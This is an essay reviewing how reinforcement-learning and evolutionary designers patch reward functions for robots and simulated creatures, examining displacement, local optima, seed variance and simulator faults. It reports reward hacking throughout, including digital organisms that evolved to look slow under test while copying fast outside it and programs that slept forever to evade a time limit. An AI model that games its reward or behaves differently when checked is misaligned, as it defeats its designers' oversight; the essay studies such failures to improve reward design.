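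So the same behavior came from a local optimum in one case and a bad reward in the other, and running more seeds would not have distinguished the two. A successful penalty also doesn't show that the reward had ranked the behaviors wrongly. Restoring the 10-point penalty on the pits would fix the agent's behavior in both cases, even though the goal already scored higher in the first.

Robot designers can't calculate the best policy, but they can score an example of the intended behavior under the same reward. If a scripted walk outscores the learned shuffle, the optimizer missed something better. A walk that scores lower is weaker evidence, because it may just be a clumsy walk. (*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses scripted policies the other way round, to show that strange gaits can match learned ones on a reference reward.)

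A second learning algorithm can also provide the comparison. Khandelwal and Gupta trained two methods on the same terrain with the same reward. The robot walked and earned more than 60 points with one method, but stood still and earned less than 10 with the other, so the reward did not favor standing still. They conclude only that their implementation of the weaker method may have been faulty.

In 2018, Irpan considered poor local optima much more common than reward hacking. One of his examples is a simulated two-legged runner that moved along on its back. He guessed that it first learned to fall forward, then learned to use a burst of force to do a backflip, which earned slightly more reward. After that, continuing upside down was easier than getting up and running. Someone who saw only the video might well conclude that the reward had a loophole.

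He based his judgment on experience rather than a count, and he made it eight years ago. It also doesn't hold for every kind of reward. *SOLE-R1* (2026) trains robots on rewards from models that estimate progress from video. It classes a failure as reward hacking if the model reports success when the robot has failed, and as a weak signal if perceived and true success are both low. Most failures were reward hacking when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, but weak signals were more common with the paper's own model.

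### Badly weighted terms and simulator faults

A designer can test for a badly weighted term by changing only its weight. When Claude added several gait and symmetry terms to the quadruped's reward, some at aggressive settings, the policies collapsed and every episode ended with the robot's body on the ground. Moderate penalties and stronger rewards for gait and tracking then produced the best runs up to that point, so fixing the collapse did not require another penalty.

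Reweighting can also exchange one fault for another. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025), a robot inspired by TARS from the film *Interstellar* was supposed to roll. It learned a twisting, frog-like hop when the reward for heading toward the goal dominated, and rocked in place when the reward for angular velocity did. It rolled only after the designers locked its outer joints at 90 degrees to form a rimless wheel.

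This resembles displacement, but nobody had penalized the hop. Rolling may even have scored highest under one of the failed rewards, and the optimizer may have been unable to find it until the locked joints narrowed the search. Scoring the successful roll under those rewards would help settle this.

Reward scale can complicate the weight test. Irpan, citing a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues, reports that multiplying the whole reward by a constant can significantly affect performance, even though it leaves the ranking of behaviors unchanged. If doubling the weight of a large term removes a fault, the change of scale may be part of the reason.

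Simulator faults need a different check, which is to run the trained policy in another environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior and separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment. In one account, simulated hide-and-seek players removed a ramp from the game by pushing it into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall. In another, a controller trained inside a neural network's imitation of the game *Doom* found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. These movements worked because of errors in the imitation, and the controller's designers warned that such policies fail in the actual game.

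Whether a flaw belongs to the reward or the environment can depend on who repairs it and how. In a *StarCraft II* benchmark, learning agents left the area they controlled, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The designers responded by changing the boundary. Dharna and colleagues remark that the behavior would have counted as reward hacking if the designers had penalized it instead. A patch history that lists only reward changes would omit this episode.

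### How much the seed changes

Irpan's best-known example of seed variance is a pendulum task. The agent applies torque to balance the pendulum upright, and the reward rises steadily as the pendulum gets closer to vertical. He ran the same program ten times, changing only the random seed, and three of the runs failed.

If a designer trained that pendulum once, changed something irrelevant and trained it again, exactly one of the two runs would work about 42% of the time. The change would appear to fix training in half of those cases and break it in the other half.

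Evidence on seed variance from robot learning in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), runs with three training seeds on four simulated manipulation tasks finished within 10 percentage points of each other on every task, and within 2.5 on three of them. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) also found little seed variance in simulated goal-reaching, with a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. But its algorithms learn from a fixed dataset, and Irpan suspected that much of the variance comes from agents collecting their own data, since a run that happens to find good examples early improves much faster.

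Other results are closer to Irpan's. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared five pairs of runs with identical configurations on FormulaOne, a simulated task. Returns within a pair differed by as much as 47%, and in four pairs the safety cost differed more than twofold at some point in training. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) tested three seeds per method on a physical humanoid with added weight and soft ground. One method failed on every seed, another gave inconsistent results, and with the proposed method the robot walked steadily on all three.

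Even the same trained policy can give different results on different days. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes a real robot arm trained by imitation, without a reward. With 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and another in none. With 200, the first seed succeeded in 3 and the second in 7, but when the second was retested six days later, it succeeded in only 2.

Training runs with similar scores can produce different behavior. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), five seeds produced simulated sprinters that covered between 98 and 101 metres in ten seconds. Their legs moved alike, but their arms did not, probably because the upper body contributes less to the reward. A designer who added a leg penalty and then noticed an odd arm swing might blame the penalty when the cause was a different seed. Seeds seem to vary most in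 the movements that affect the reward least, and unpenalized faults are likely to appear in those same movements.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that confidence intervals on a benchmark of simulated safety tasks narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that, so they normally used ten. Five seeds may be enough to notice that a common behavior has vanished, but often not enough to establish what replaced it.

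### Changes besides the reward

Designers often change several things between rounds. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that longer training and larger models can change behavior, sometimes abruptly, under the same reward. In Khandelwal and Gupta's project, the simulator kept freezing on terrain with boxes and stairs, which made comparisons between rewards hard to interpret until Claude switched to smoother terrain. Claude added the new reward terms only after that switch.

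Even the type of processor can change the results of training. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran 832 settings twice with identical code and seeds, but distributed them differently across a mixed set of computers, and 443 gave different results. Repeats on one machine matched exactly, but the same setting gave 1.6 collisions on one type of processor and 2.0 on another. Several agents were learning in the same space, which magnifies tiny rounding differences. A simpler hovering task in *GzDRL* (2026) reproduced exactly with a fixed seed, while final return varied by about 7% across seeds.

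The practical remedy is to retrain the old reward alongside the new one, with the same software, machines and training time.

### Five seeds before and after a patch

Suppose a designer trains the two-legged robot with five random seeds, and it learns to hop in most runs. The designer adds a penalty on vertical speed that lowers the reward for hopping by about 3 points and for other gaits by almost nothing, then trains five more runs. The scores below are invented and include only the original reward terms.

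| Seed | Before the patch | Score | After the patch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hops | 12.1 | Shuffles | 11.0 |
| 2 | Hops | 11.9 | Shuffles | 10.8 |
| 3 | Shuffles | 10.9 | Walks | 10.0 |
| 4 | Hops | 12.0 | Stands still | 4.0 |
| 5 | Hops | 11.8 | Shuffles | 11.1 |

Hopping fell from four runs to none. A drop that large would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so the penalty probably reduced hopping. The designer accepts the walk but not the shuffling or the standing.

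The shuffles score about 11 on the original reward terms, nearly as much as the hops, by following the commanded speed. The standing robot scores 4, so only the shuffles are candidates for displacement. The robot moves its feet together when it hops but alternates them when it shuffles, so even if this is displacement, it is poor evidence that training produced the *nearest* unblocked strategy.

Shuffling rose from one run to three, but chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 26% of the time. If the same proportions held over fifteen seeds per reward, that figure would fall to about 3%. Suppose the designer trains the extra seeds and the proportions hold. The patched runs also trained for twice as long, so the designer retrains with the old reward for the longer time. The old reward still produces mostly hopping, so longer training doesn't explain the rise in shuffling.

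Seed 3 provides a check for a local optimum. Its walk scores 10 under the new reward and the shuffles score about 11, so the shuffling runs did not lose reward by missing this walk, though they may have missed a better one. The standing robot did lose reward, since it earns 4 and the walk earns 10. Doubling the vertical-speed penalty doesn't stop the shuffling, because the body barely rises. The shuffle also works equally well in a second simulator.

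The shuffling runs are therefore cases of displacement, while the standing run is stuck in a local optimum. A penalty on dragging feet might stop the shuffling. The standing run needs better exploration, because walking already scores 6 points more than standing.

### What the published record leaves out

Few published accounts contain enough detail for this procedure. A paper about a working robot usually gives the final reward but little detail about the failed versions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* therefore relied on asking authors directly how they had designed their rewards. All eight author teams that described their process had used trial and error. Of the ten papers it examined closely, only one fully specified the reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

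It also found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, and suggested that trial and error had probably already caught them. A sensible published reward might therefore have needed anywhere from zero to dozens of patches.

People often retell failures that make good stories, so a reader may come across many accounts of a single case. In 2016, OpenAI researchers described a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Two years later, it was still the most compelling video of a bad reward that Irpan could find. Dharna and colleagues tell the story again in 2026.

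A patch that works rarely gets this attention unless the fault was funny. *AI Finds A Way* describes a *Pokémon* agent that earned reward for seeing new screens and stayed in the first town to watch the animated flowers and water. Its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. For this fault, one patch was enough for convergence, and the case was recorded because the agent's behavior was funny.

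Irpan's room-navigation story is secondhand, and so is his example of a robot hand and a hammer. Dharna and colleagues improve on this with 26 accounts, 16 of which are new and come from the researchers involved. But even firsthand accounts can leave the order of events unclear. Dharna and colleagues introduce the *StarCraft II* episode by saying that the agents broke the simulator after the designers had patched an earlier exploit, in which agents let enemy shields regenerate so they could damage them again for more reward. Jakob Foerster, who supplied the later account, places the escape from the controlled area in the first experiments without reward shaping, when there would have been no reward for damaging shields. If he is right, the patch did not cause the escape.

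## Patch histories in manipulation and evolved robots

Irpan repeats a story from a talk by another researcher, whose team was training a simulated robot hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. At first the reward measured only how far the nail went into the hole, and the hand punched the nail in without using the hammer. The team then added a reward for picking up the hammer and retrained, after which the hand picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

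Irpan doesn't name the speaker or give an ending. The record therefore consists of two unwanted behaviors with one patch between them, told secondhand.

The throw looks like displacement. The patch got the hand to pick up the hammer, as intended, and a thrown hammer can push a nail in and so earn the original reward. But Irpan doesn't say how far the nail moved. If the hammer barely touched it, the hand may have been earning little beyond the pick-up reward, and the problem would be that it never learned to hammer. Scoring a scripted hammer swing under the patched reward would help settle this. Irpan also doesn't say how many seeds produced the throw or whether anything besides the reward changed.

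Throwing the hammer skips the swing, as punching did, but it is arguably closer to what the team wanted because the hammer now hits the nail. An obvious next patch would reward the hand for holding the hammer at contact. The hand might then swing the hammer properly, or it might press the nail in with the side of the handle.

### Stacking one brick on another

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) describe their own failures in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, so their account is more direct than the hammer story. They trained a simulated arm with three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never lift a brick and place it on another. They therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, and ran into several unexpected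 failures while designing them.

In one case, the arm flipped the brick over. Popov and colleagues explain that they had calculated the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick". Irpan, retelling the case, adds that the reward for lifting depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is tipped over, even though the brick stays on the table.

In another failure, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impractical. In a third, it held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

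The final reward at each step is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the bricks are stacked} \\ 0.25 + 0.25\,p_2 & \text{if the arm has lifted the first brick} \\ 0.125 & \text{if the fingers are at the first brick} \\ 0.125\,p_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and only the first line that applies counts. Both *p₁* and *p₂* have the form 1 − tanh²(*wd*), where *d* is a distance and *w* a fixed weight, so they approach 1 as the distance shrinks. For *p₁* the distance runs from the fingers to the first brick, and for *p₂* from the first brick to its place on top of the second. "Lifted" means at least 3 centimetres above the table, a height that the brick can reach only if the arm is holding it, according to Popov and colleagues. If they are right, flipping the brick no longer earns the lifting reward.

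Stacking would also earn more in total than holding. Assume the arm has lifted the brick with 60 steps left, and lowering it into place takes ten steps at only 0.125 points each. Holding the brick just above its destination would earn at most 30 points over those 60 steps. Stacking would earn 1.25 points on the way down and 50 afterwards, ignoring any discount on later rewards. The arm still has to go through ten low-reward steps before the higher-reward ones, so the paper's explanation of the third failure is at least as consistent with a local optimum as with a reward that was higher for holding than for stacking.

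No term in the final reward describes a good grip. The bad grip may have disappeared once the arm began to stack, because stacking a brick earns at least twice as much reward per step as holding one, and only some grips allow stacking. The trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions, which shows convergence for this simulated arm, task and test.

Popov and colleagues don't report how many rounds of revision the reward took. Each failure may have appeared after the last was fixed, or they may have turned up in separate drafts of the reward. Irpan guesses from the number of terms and coefficients that the design took a lot of time. But several of the terms are there to help the arm learn. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. With a further reward for reaching the brick, it learned to grasp much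 sooner but still never stacked. It learned the whole task only with the two distance terms.

They also avoided the need for these extra terms by starting some training runs partway through the task, at points along the path of an arm that had already learned it. The reward for a finished stack was then enough, and every seed learned the task within a million steps. That reward contains no lifting term, so flipping the brick earns nothing. The method needs a human demonstrator or a trained policy that can already do part of the task, which a designer facing a new task may not have.

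### Creatures that should have jumped

The optimizer can also be an evolutionary algorithm. It scores a population of simulated creatures with a *fitness function*, the equivalent of a reward function, then copies the best ones with random changes and repeats. Evolution often changes a creature's body as well as its controller, so it can find bodies that score well, whereas a four-legged robot trained with reinforcement learning keeps the same legs.

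Krcah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, describes a method for breeding such creatures that labels each part of a creature's neural network when the part first appears. The labels let the algorithm match up and combine parents whose networks have different structures. Krcah bred creatures to jump as high as possible, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened. Krcah is a co-author of that paper, so the account is firsthand, though it appeared ten years later.

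His first fitness function was the greatest height the creature's center of gravity reached during the test. It produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. It also occasionally produced tall towers that scored well by standing still.

To close this loophole, Krcah changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that was closest to the ground at the start, so a motionless tower would score nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and, judging by their scores, appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before.

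Krcah watched the creatures and saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. The score was the height of the block that had started lowest, which was the foot.

The heights below are the creatures' scores on both measures, in centimetres. The jumper's heights come from Krcah's first experiments, assuming that its center of gravity starts about halfway up its body. The towers' heights are invented.

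| Creature | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Small creature that jumps | 15 | 7 |
| Tower that stands still | 70 | 0 |
| Tower that topples | 70 | 70 |

The new measure eliminates the standing tower's score but doesn't reduce the toppling tower's. A top-heavy tower would also have scored well under the first measure, even before it began to fall, so it earns the original reward in the same way as the standing tower. It is also nearly the same creature, with a kick added. This is the clearest example of a nearest unblocked strategy among the robot cases here.

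The table also shows that the small jumpers were never the best solution under either measure. They were common under the first measure presumably because the algorithm often failed to find towers. If Krcah had bred just a few populations, he might have seen only jumpers and kept a faulty fitness function.

A safer measure would record the greatest height reached by the lowest point of the whole body at each moment. A creature that turned over while always keeping some part on the ground would score zero, and a real jumper would still get its 7 centimetres. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether Krcah tried this or any other fix, so the reported patch history ends with the somersault.

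### Why a similar trick ended after one patch

Karl Sims, a pioneer of evolving simulated creatures and one of Lehman's co-authors, met a similar problem in 1994. He scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motions. Instead, they evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which turned their height into speed. Some added a somersault to travel further.

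Sims let each creature settle at the start of the simulation before rewarding motion. His creatures went on to walk, and the account includes no further faults in this task.

In both Sims's and Krcah's experiments, creatures benefited from starting out tall. Sims's patch probably worked because it removed the advantage that all the falling creatures shared. A creature that toppled stiffly and one that somersaulted both used up their height before scoring began. Krcah's patch removed the reward for one use of height, standing still, but left another available. A settling period might not have solved his problem, though, because a balanced tower could stay upright until the period ended and then kick.

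So the two histories differ less because of the task than because of how much each patch covered. A designer who identifies what the unwanted behavior depends on, in these cases height that the creature had from the start, has a better chance of preventing similar behaviors too. Sims may also have been lucky. The account doesn't say whether he considered other fixes first, and Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions as a kind of "greatest hits", which favors surprises over routine repairs.

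### A longer history without robots

The longest fully ordered history in the collection involves computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Charles Ofria, a digital evolution researcher, wanted to study how these programs cope with high mutation rates, so he needed to stop them from copying themselves faster. After every mutation, his system paused, tested the mutant alone, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

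The organisms' copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had given them the same inputs in every test, and they had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared, so they looked dead in the test but copied quickly outside it.

He changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed those tasks half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and half of its kind would then copy themselves faster in the normal environment.

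Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each family line while the organisms lived and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Both evasions let the organisms copy themselves faster, and both depended on looking slow in the test, so the second is displacement and closely related to the first. The first two rules judged the organisms by their behavior in a separate test. The last rule directly measured what Ofria cared about in the organisms' normal environment, so they could no longer exploit a difference between the two settings. Robot designers can't always do the same, because nobody has a direct measure of a natural-looking gait.

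Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Its users limited each program's processor time to prevent runaway computation, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. These programs never finish, much like the runaway programs the limit was meant to stop. In this and other GenProg cases, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviors "eventually" produced properly repaired programs, but Lehman and colleagues don't report how many changes that took.

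### When the patch isn't a penalty

Yudkowsky's argument is about penalties, while the hammer team added a reward and Krcah replaced his measure altogether. For an added reward, the distinction hardly matters. Giving the hand 5 points for picking up the hammer ranks all behaviors the same way as subtracting 5 points for not picking it up, because the two scores differ by 5 points on every run. The distinction does matter if the points arrive at every step and the robot can end the episode early, because only penalties then let it improve its score by quitting, as Irpan's agent did by walking out of the room.

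An added reward is usually broader than a penalty on the fault, though. A penalty on punching would have left the hand free to drive the nail in with its wrist. The reward for picking up the hammer put every method that didn't involve picking it up at a disadvantage, including those nobody had thought of. The hand still found a bad method that did involve picking up the hammer, so the reward's breadth helped only partly.

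Replacing a measure is riskier because it amounts to adding the new score and subtracting the old one, which can raise the score of a behavior that used to do badly. The next fault may then be unrelated to the previous one. It therefore matters that the toppling tower would also have done well under Krcah's first measure.

Some repairs change the simulator rather than the reward. Some of the swimming creatures Sims evolved reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts, which exploited accumulated errors in the calculation of motion. Jumping creatures threw themselves into the air by knocking two of their own corners together in a certain way. After Sims repaired the simulator, his creatures eventually evolved ways of moving that obeyed its physics. In the video game *NERO*, evolved robots wiggled up vertical walls because of a bug in the game engine. After the developers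 fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

A penalty lowers the reward for a behavior, but these repairs made the exploit and any variants that needed the same bug impossible. They are therefore weak evidence about penalties, even when one repair was enough. In another case, soft robots shrank to a few cells because the simulator used coarser time steps for smaller bodies. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them out made the robots vibrate and drift along. The designers raised the minimum body size, increased damping on contact with the ground and adjusted the time steps, so nobody can tell from the account which change mattered.

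Fixing one flaw in a simulator doesn't always stop a search from exploiting another. William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, and the next search found very low energies by breaking a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Another patch might have been enough, or the model might have had many more flaws.

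In the table below, a round is one patch followed by another run of the optimizer. The accounts are firsthand except for the hammer story, which is secondhand.

| Case | Patch | What came next | Same reward source? | Rounds recorded | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer and nail | Reward for picking up the hammer | Hand throws the hammer at the nail | Probably | 1 | Not reported |
| Brick stacking | Correct reference point for lifting | Two other faults, in unknown order | Unclear | Not given | Converged, with 95.5% success |
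| Jumping creatures | Height of the block that started lowest | Tall creatures somersault | Yes | 1 | Not reported |
| Walking creatures | Time to settle before scoring | Active locomotion | No unwanted successor | 1 | Converged |
| Self-copying programs | Varied test inputs | Organisms speed up only some of the time | Yes | 1st of 2 | Patched again |
| Self-copying programs | Speed limit along each family line | Speeds stop rising | No unwanted successor | 2nd of 2 | Converged |
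| Program repair | Limit on processor time | Programs sleep forever | Unclear | Not given | Converged eventually |
| Carbon atoms | Ban on atoms sharing a point | Another physical law broken | Yes | 1 | Abandoned |

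## Patch histories in legged locomotion

*Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) records in unusual detail how a walking reward was built up. The team wanted a single controller that could make Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit stand, walk and switch between the two on command. They collected reward terms from earlier studies, started with the few that describe the command, and added more after watching what the trained policies did.

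### Five ways to stop Digit hopping

The first three terms rewarded Digit for moving at the commanded velocity, facing the commanded direction and keeping its torso level. Digit learned to hop on both feet, which satisfied the commands, but the designers wanted it to walk.

In the experiments, five changes each produced walking when applied alone. Four changed the reward: a term for keeping the body at a set height, a clock that rewards each foot for touching the ground at set times, a term for switching contact between the feet, and a term for having only one foot on the ground. The fifth was tuning the exploration noise, the randomness that the optimizer adds to the robot's actions during training so that the robot tries new movements.

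Digit hopped in one case and walked in the other under the same three reward terms, since exploration noise is not part of the reward. Unless the two gaits scored the same, at least one was probably a local optimum. In the ranking model, hopping persists until the designer lowers its score, but here the designers could eliminate it without changing the reward. They don't report each gait's score, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the reward favored hopping.

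None of the four reward changes led to a third gait, as far as the paper reports. That counts against displacement, although the list includes only changes that worked.

The designers chose the single-foot term because it was the most reliable, constrained the gait least and needed no tuning. When Digit is commanded to walk, the term gives a reward at every time step in which exactly one foot touches the ground, or did so within the last 0.2 seconds. This grace period lets both feet stay on the ground briefly while the robot shifts its weight between them.

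A robot hopping on one leg would collect nearly all of this reward. A robot hopping on two legs could collect much of it by landing one foot slightly before the other, because one time step of single contact earns the reward for the next ten. Yudkowsky's argument would lead a designer to look for these nearest unblocked strategies, but van Marum and colleagues mention neither. The optimizer also encouraged left-right symmetry, which may have made one-legged hopping less likely.

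### Why the reward ignores the feet when Digit stands

When the command is to stand, the contact term gives the same reward whatever the feet do. Rewarding Digit for keeping both feet down would have caused two problems. If someone shoves the robot, it may have to lift a foot to avoid falling, and it would lose reward for doing so. A walking robot told to stand would also put its feet down in the closest position that brought both into contact, even if another stance was more stable.

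The designers instead relied on the other terms, most of which give more reward when the robot stands still on two feet than when it steps in place. The designers don't say whether they had seen these two faults in training or only foresaw them. A patch history leaves out any fault the designer foresaw, so it can list fewer faults than the designer dealt with.

Other groups made the opposite choice. In *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025), the reward term that matches a humanoid's feet to a walking rhythm also rewards keeping both feet on the ground when the command is to stand. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) likewise rewards sustained foot contact at near-zero speed, to promote a stable posture. A robot that works with its hands may benefit more from planted feet than from the freedom to step.

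### The twelve terms

With the contact term added to the first three, Digit learned to stand and walk reliably in simulation. The other eight terms improve the style of its movement and help the policy work on the physical robot.

| Term | What it encourages | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Moving at the commanded forward and sideways speeds | 0.15 each |
| Yaw | Facing the commanded way | 0.1 |
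| Roll and pitch | Keeping the torso level | 0.2 |
| Foot contact | Having one foot on the ground when walking | 0.1 |
| Body height | Keeping the body at a consistent height | 0.05 |
| Foot air time | Taking longer, less frequent steps | 1.0 |
| Foot orientation | Pointing the feet straight ahead, except in turns | 0.05 |
| Foot position | Placing the feet well when standing | 0.05 |
| Arms | Keeping the arms near a set pose | 0.03 |
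| Body acceleration | Avoiding jerky body movement | 0.1 |
| Action difference | Changing the joint targets gradually | 0.02 |
| Torque | Using little torque | 0.02 |

The air-time term has a large weight because it applies only when a foot lands. Each landing subtracts 0.4 points and adds one point for every second the foot was in the air, so a step with 0.3 seconds in the air scores −0.1 and one with 0.5 seconds scores 0.1. Without this term, Digit stepped too quickly, and the designers suspected those step rates were local optima.

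They had the same doubt about the style terms in general, because they could not tell whether the first four terms were inadequate or the optimizer was failing to maximize them. Some of the eight later terms may therefore compensate for a weak optimizer rather than for something missing from the reward.

### What hardware tests exposed

The group tested the physical Digit by pulling it with a weighted rope that released after a set time. The pulls ranged from 79 to 214 newtons and lasted 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Digit failed under the strongest and longest backward pull. When pulled sideways, it sometimes withstood a stronger pull but fell under a weaker one.

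The designers fixed this without changing the reward. In training, each simulated push had lasted only 0.02 seconds, with a force of 200 to 800 newtons. Its impulse (force multiplied by time) was at most 16 newton-seconds, about as much as the lightest and shortest pull in the test range would deliver, while the heaviest and longest would deliver 107. The designers retrained Digit with pushes of 20 to 200 newtons that lasted as long as the test pulls. Digit then withstood every pull, including one of 258 newtons for half a second, the most the device could produce.

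The researchers also held each walking or standing command for longer during the new training, hoping to reduce drift. The more varied pushes are a more likely reason for the better balance. Early informal tests had suggested they wouldn't help, so the researchers needed a better test to find this fix.

Other problems remained. When told to walk at 1 metre per second, Digit averaged 1.13, although in simulation it had moved slightly too slowly. It also stomped and used at least 33 joules more per metre than the manufacturer's controller. The designers suspected it was bracing for a push at every step and proposed that the next version of the reward favor softer landings.

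The stomping doesn't seem to be displacement caused by the contact term, because a second controller, trained with a clock-based reward, also stomped. The retrained controller's energy use could not be measured because the robot was damaged. The published history therefore records one reward change that stopped the hopping, one training change that stopped the falls, and a further reward change that had not yet been made.

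### Paying for arrival instead of speed

Digit's designers kept the usual goal of following a commanded velocity. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, replaced that goal for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A robot jumping over a gap has to speed up and then slow down, and a velocity-tracking reward charges it for doing so. They gave the robot a target between 1 and 5 metres away and six seconds to get there. The task reward at each moment is

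$$r_{\text{task}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{T_r}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1+d^2} & \text{during the last } T_r \text{ seconds} \\ 0 & \text{before that} \end{cases}$$

where *d* is the distance to the target and *T_r* is one second.

If *T_r* is too short, the policy learns to jump or lean toward the target at the last moment, because the robot's body only has to be near the target for an instant and the simulation resets before the fall reduces its reward. A real robot would crash. When *T_r* is one second, the robot has to stop at the target and stay there, so the designers could prevent the lunge by choosing a longer period instead of adding a penalty.

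Kyle Morgenstein, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, gives a different explanation for the success of similar projects from the same laboratory. In a webinar for the company Humanoid, he said that it helped to let the policy observe how much time was left, because it could then learn that it didn't need to throw its body at the goal. Rudin and colleagues' policy had both a countdown like this and the longer period, and they don't report testing the two separately.

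### Why the robot waited and then ran

The reward for ANYmal also included penalties on joint acceleration, torque, collisions, abrupt changes in action and foot acceleration. Walking incurs more of these penalties than standing still. The optimizer also discounts later rewards, so the penalties for walking count less if the robot puts it off.

Suppose each step counts 1% less than the one before, and the robot acts 50 times a second. A penalty four seconds into the run then counts only 13% as much as the same penalty at the start. The task reward arrives in the last second whether the robot moves early or late, so the policy learned to wait and then suddenly run to the target.

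Rudin and colleagues added a penalty of 1 for each step in which the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. They needed this stalling penalty only because the other penalties, which were meant to discourage rough movement, encouraged a sprint when combined with discounting.

A robot could avoid the new penalty by creeping at 0.11 metres per second. Rudin and colleagues don't report this behaviour. They might not have minded it much, because a robot that crept toward the target would be using the available time, as they wanted.

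The arrival reward also removed the need for an air-time reward. Designers usually add this term to lengthen a robot's steps, because a robot that follows a velocity command tends to take many small ones, which keep its body moving steadily. Trained with the arrival reward, ANYmal took long steps without the extra term.

They also tried rewarding closeness to the target throughout the run. The best policy under that reward reaches the target as fast as possible, and they considered the resulting movements too aggressive to risk on the real robot. Each goal thus had its own faults. Velocity tracking led to small steps, rewarding closeness throughout led to rushing, and rewarding arrival only late in the run led to lunging or waiting.

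One fault remained under the arrival reward. In every training run, the robot learned to walk in only one direction relative to its body, and turned around when it should have walked sideways or backwards. Rudin and colleagues attributed the fault to a local optimum because the direction varied from run to run. They left it for future work, but the physical robot still climbed a 0.55-metre box and jumped a 0.6-metre gap.

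### Stutter steps and the penalty for falling

Morgenstein also discusses a humanoid that crossed obstacles and jumped gaps but kept taking small, hesitant steps to steady itself, which he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome". He suggests that this behavior may make sense in simulation, where falling over usually carries the largest penalty, so a policy learns to stay upright above all else.

This explanation is plausible, but he offers no experiment in which reducing the penalty removed the stutter. At the end of the talk, he attributes the difference between drunken and smooth robots to system identification, or how accurately the designers have measured the robot they are simulating. Changing the penalty and the robot model separately could test the two explanations.

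Morgenstein's advice on rewards suggests why designers add a large falling penalty. A robot that loses more reward than it gains at each step learns to end the run by falling, much as Irpan's agent walked out of the room. Designers often respond by penalizing the fall. If Morgenstein is right about the stutter, the sequence would be too many penalties, deliberate falling, a penalty for falling, and then stutter steps. He doesn't describe any one project that went through all these stages, though, so this patch history is possible but undocumented.

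He prefers to give the robot a small reward for every step it stays up, which keeps the total positive early in training. *Shape Your Body* goes further by replacing a negative total with zero before adding part of such a reward. The robot then gains nothing by ending the run early. But once the total has reached zero, further faults in the same step do not reduce the reward.

### Terms that many robots share

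*Shape Your Body* uses the same 23 reward terms for 50 simulated robots, of which 15 have four legs, 31 have two and 4 have six. Only the default joint positions and motor settings are specified for each robot, and everything else adjusts automatically to properties such as size, mass or number of joints. *Shape Your Body* gives no reasons for individual terms, but some correspond to faults that other designers have described. One term penalizes lifting both feet of a left-right pair at once, which would discourage Digit's hop. Another penalizes steps with less than about 0.4 seconds in the air, the same threshold used for Digit.

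Many lists share weights as well as terms. The table below compares weights from *Shape Your Body* with those in three papers on four-legged robots: *SLR* (2024), *Bridge the Gap* (2025), in which robots walk on a bouncing bridge, and *CARO* (2026). Every row except the first is a penalty.

| Term | *SLR* | *Bridge the Gap* | *CARO* | *Shape Your Body* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
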